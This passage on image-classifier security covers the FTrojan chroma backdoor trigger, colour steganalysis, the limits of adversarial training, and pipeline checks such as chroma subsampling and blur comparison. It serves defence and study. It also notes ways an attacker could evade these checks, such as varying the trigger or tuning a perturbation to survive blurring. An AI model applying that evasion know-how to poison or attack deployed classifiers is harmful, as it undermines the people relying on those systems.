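Wang and colleagues later searched for FTrojan's chroma trigger by applying three standard methods for finding unusual data to the pictures' frequencies. Of the pictures ranked most unusual, 5% to 6% were poisoned, compared with 5% of the whole dataset, so the methods did about as well as picking at random. Unlike the detector by Zeng and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues did not test, these methods had no examples to learn from. FTrojan changes only two coefficients in each chroma block, so a method that weights more than a thousand coefficients equally could easily miss the change.

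A developer might be able to detect FTrojan by averaging the chroma coefficients of all the pictures that share a label, because FTrojan adds the same amount to the same coefficients every time. If an attacker poisoned a random 5% of CIFAR-10, about a third of the pictures with the target label would contain the trigger. The target label's average coefficient at each of the trigger's two positions would be about 10 units too high, while the averages for other labels would stay near normal. A trigger that varied from picture to picture could evade this check.

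### Colour steganalysis

Steganalysis is the search for statistical traces that hidden data leaves in a file. Most camera sensors record only red, green or blue at each pixel, and software fills in the other two values from neighbouring pixels. This links the fine detail in the three channels. Raising Cb disturbs the link because it raises blue and lowers green by about a fifth as much.

A colour detector predicts each pixel value from its neighbours and records the error. It counts how often particular combinations of errors occur across red, green and blue, and compares the counts with those from clean and altered pictures. Miroslav Goljan, Jessica Fridrich and Rémi Cogranne introduced a well-known set of these measurements in 2014. For a 2019 contest on detecting data hidden in JPEGs, Yassine Yousfi and colleagues trained separate networks on luma, on chroma and on all three channels,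 then combined their results.

A chroma trigger that changes values by several levels should leave stronger traces than ordinary steganography, which often changes them by just one. But resizing, sharpening and repeated compression also disturb the links between channels, so a detector trained on pictures straight from cameras may flag many harmless pictures from the web. These detectors were also designed to find hidden messages, and it's unclear how well they work on chroma triggers or adversarial examples.

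### Why adversarial training may miss colour shifts

Adversarial training usually limits how much its examples can change RGB values, so the model is trained only on small colour changes. There is little reason to expect this to make the model robust to the much larger changes that colour shifting can make at a strong edge.

Aydin and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Limiting each colour shift to less than a pixel did not lower the attack's 67% success rate on the model trained against PGD, but it cut the rate from 73% to 45% on the model trained against FGSM. However, the weakness may not be specific to colour, because Carlini and Wagner's attack, which limits the total size of the change instead of the largest change to any value, did about as well as the unrestricted shift on the PGD-trained model. Aydin and colleagues give a budget of 8/255 for these tests but don't say whether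 it applied to the colour shifts.

The obvious remedy is to add colour shifts to the training examples, but changing colour too freely could leave the model as colour-blind as the robot. Training could instead alter only fine chroma and keep each object's average colour the same. The model could then learn to ignore fine colour patterns and still tell a red ball from a blue one. This would not protect it against coarse colour patterns.

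### Checks for a pipeline owner

The simplest check is to look at each file's colour format when it arrives. A JPEG's header gives its chroma resolution. A 4:2:0 file cannot store a one-pixel colour checkerboard, while a 4:4:4 JPEG or a PNG can. An unusual format is weak evidence of tampering, because screenshots and edited pictures often arrive as PNGs. Converting every image to 4:2:0 before both training and use may be more useful. The arithmetic of averaging implies that this removes fine colour patterns, and it would probably reduce accuracy only slightly. The loss was about a point at most in the tests by dos Santos and colleagues.

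The owner should also use one fixed decoder for training, review and deployment. Otherwise, a reviewer may approve pixels that differ from those the model receives. *SysNoise* found that changing the decoder lowered a classifier's accuracy by up to about 1.1 points, but it tested only ordinary pictures. A fixed decoder makes results more consistent, but it also lets an attacker tune a perturbation to known software. A small test picture can confirm that the decoder is set up correctly, but it must be in colour because a grey one would not reveal errors in handling chroma. It should contain a patch of pure red to reveal swapped channels, a brick-coloured patch to reveal the wrong conversion weights, and a sharp colour edge to show how the decoder enlarges chroma.

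Finally, the owner can run the model twice, once on the full picture and once after blurring Cb and Cr, and flag any picture for which the answer changes. Weilin Xu, David Evans and Yanjun Qi proposed a similar comparison in 2017, called feature squeezing, which reduced the number of colour levels and smoothed the whole picture. For FTrojan, blurring should remove the trigger and change the answer from the attacker's label back to the correct one. The owner would first need to measure how often blurring changes the answer on known clean pictures. Converting to greyscale instead would change too many answers on the NIPS 2017 images, where the drop in accuracy alone means that at least 13% would differ.

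Little direct evidence supports the chroma version of this check. The check would miss a coarse pattern that survived the blur, and an attacker who knew about it could search for a perturbation that produces the same wrong answer with and without the blur. Running the model on several versions of the picture, with chroma averaged over 4, 16 and 64 pixels, would make that search harder but also flag more ordinary pictures.
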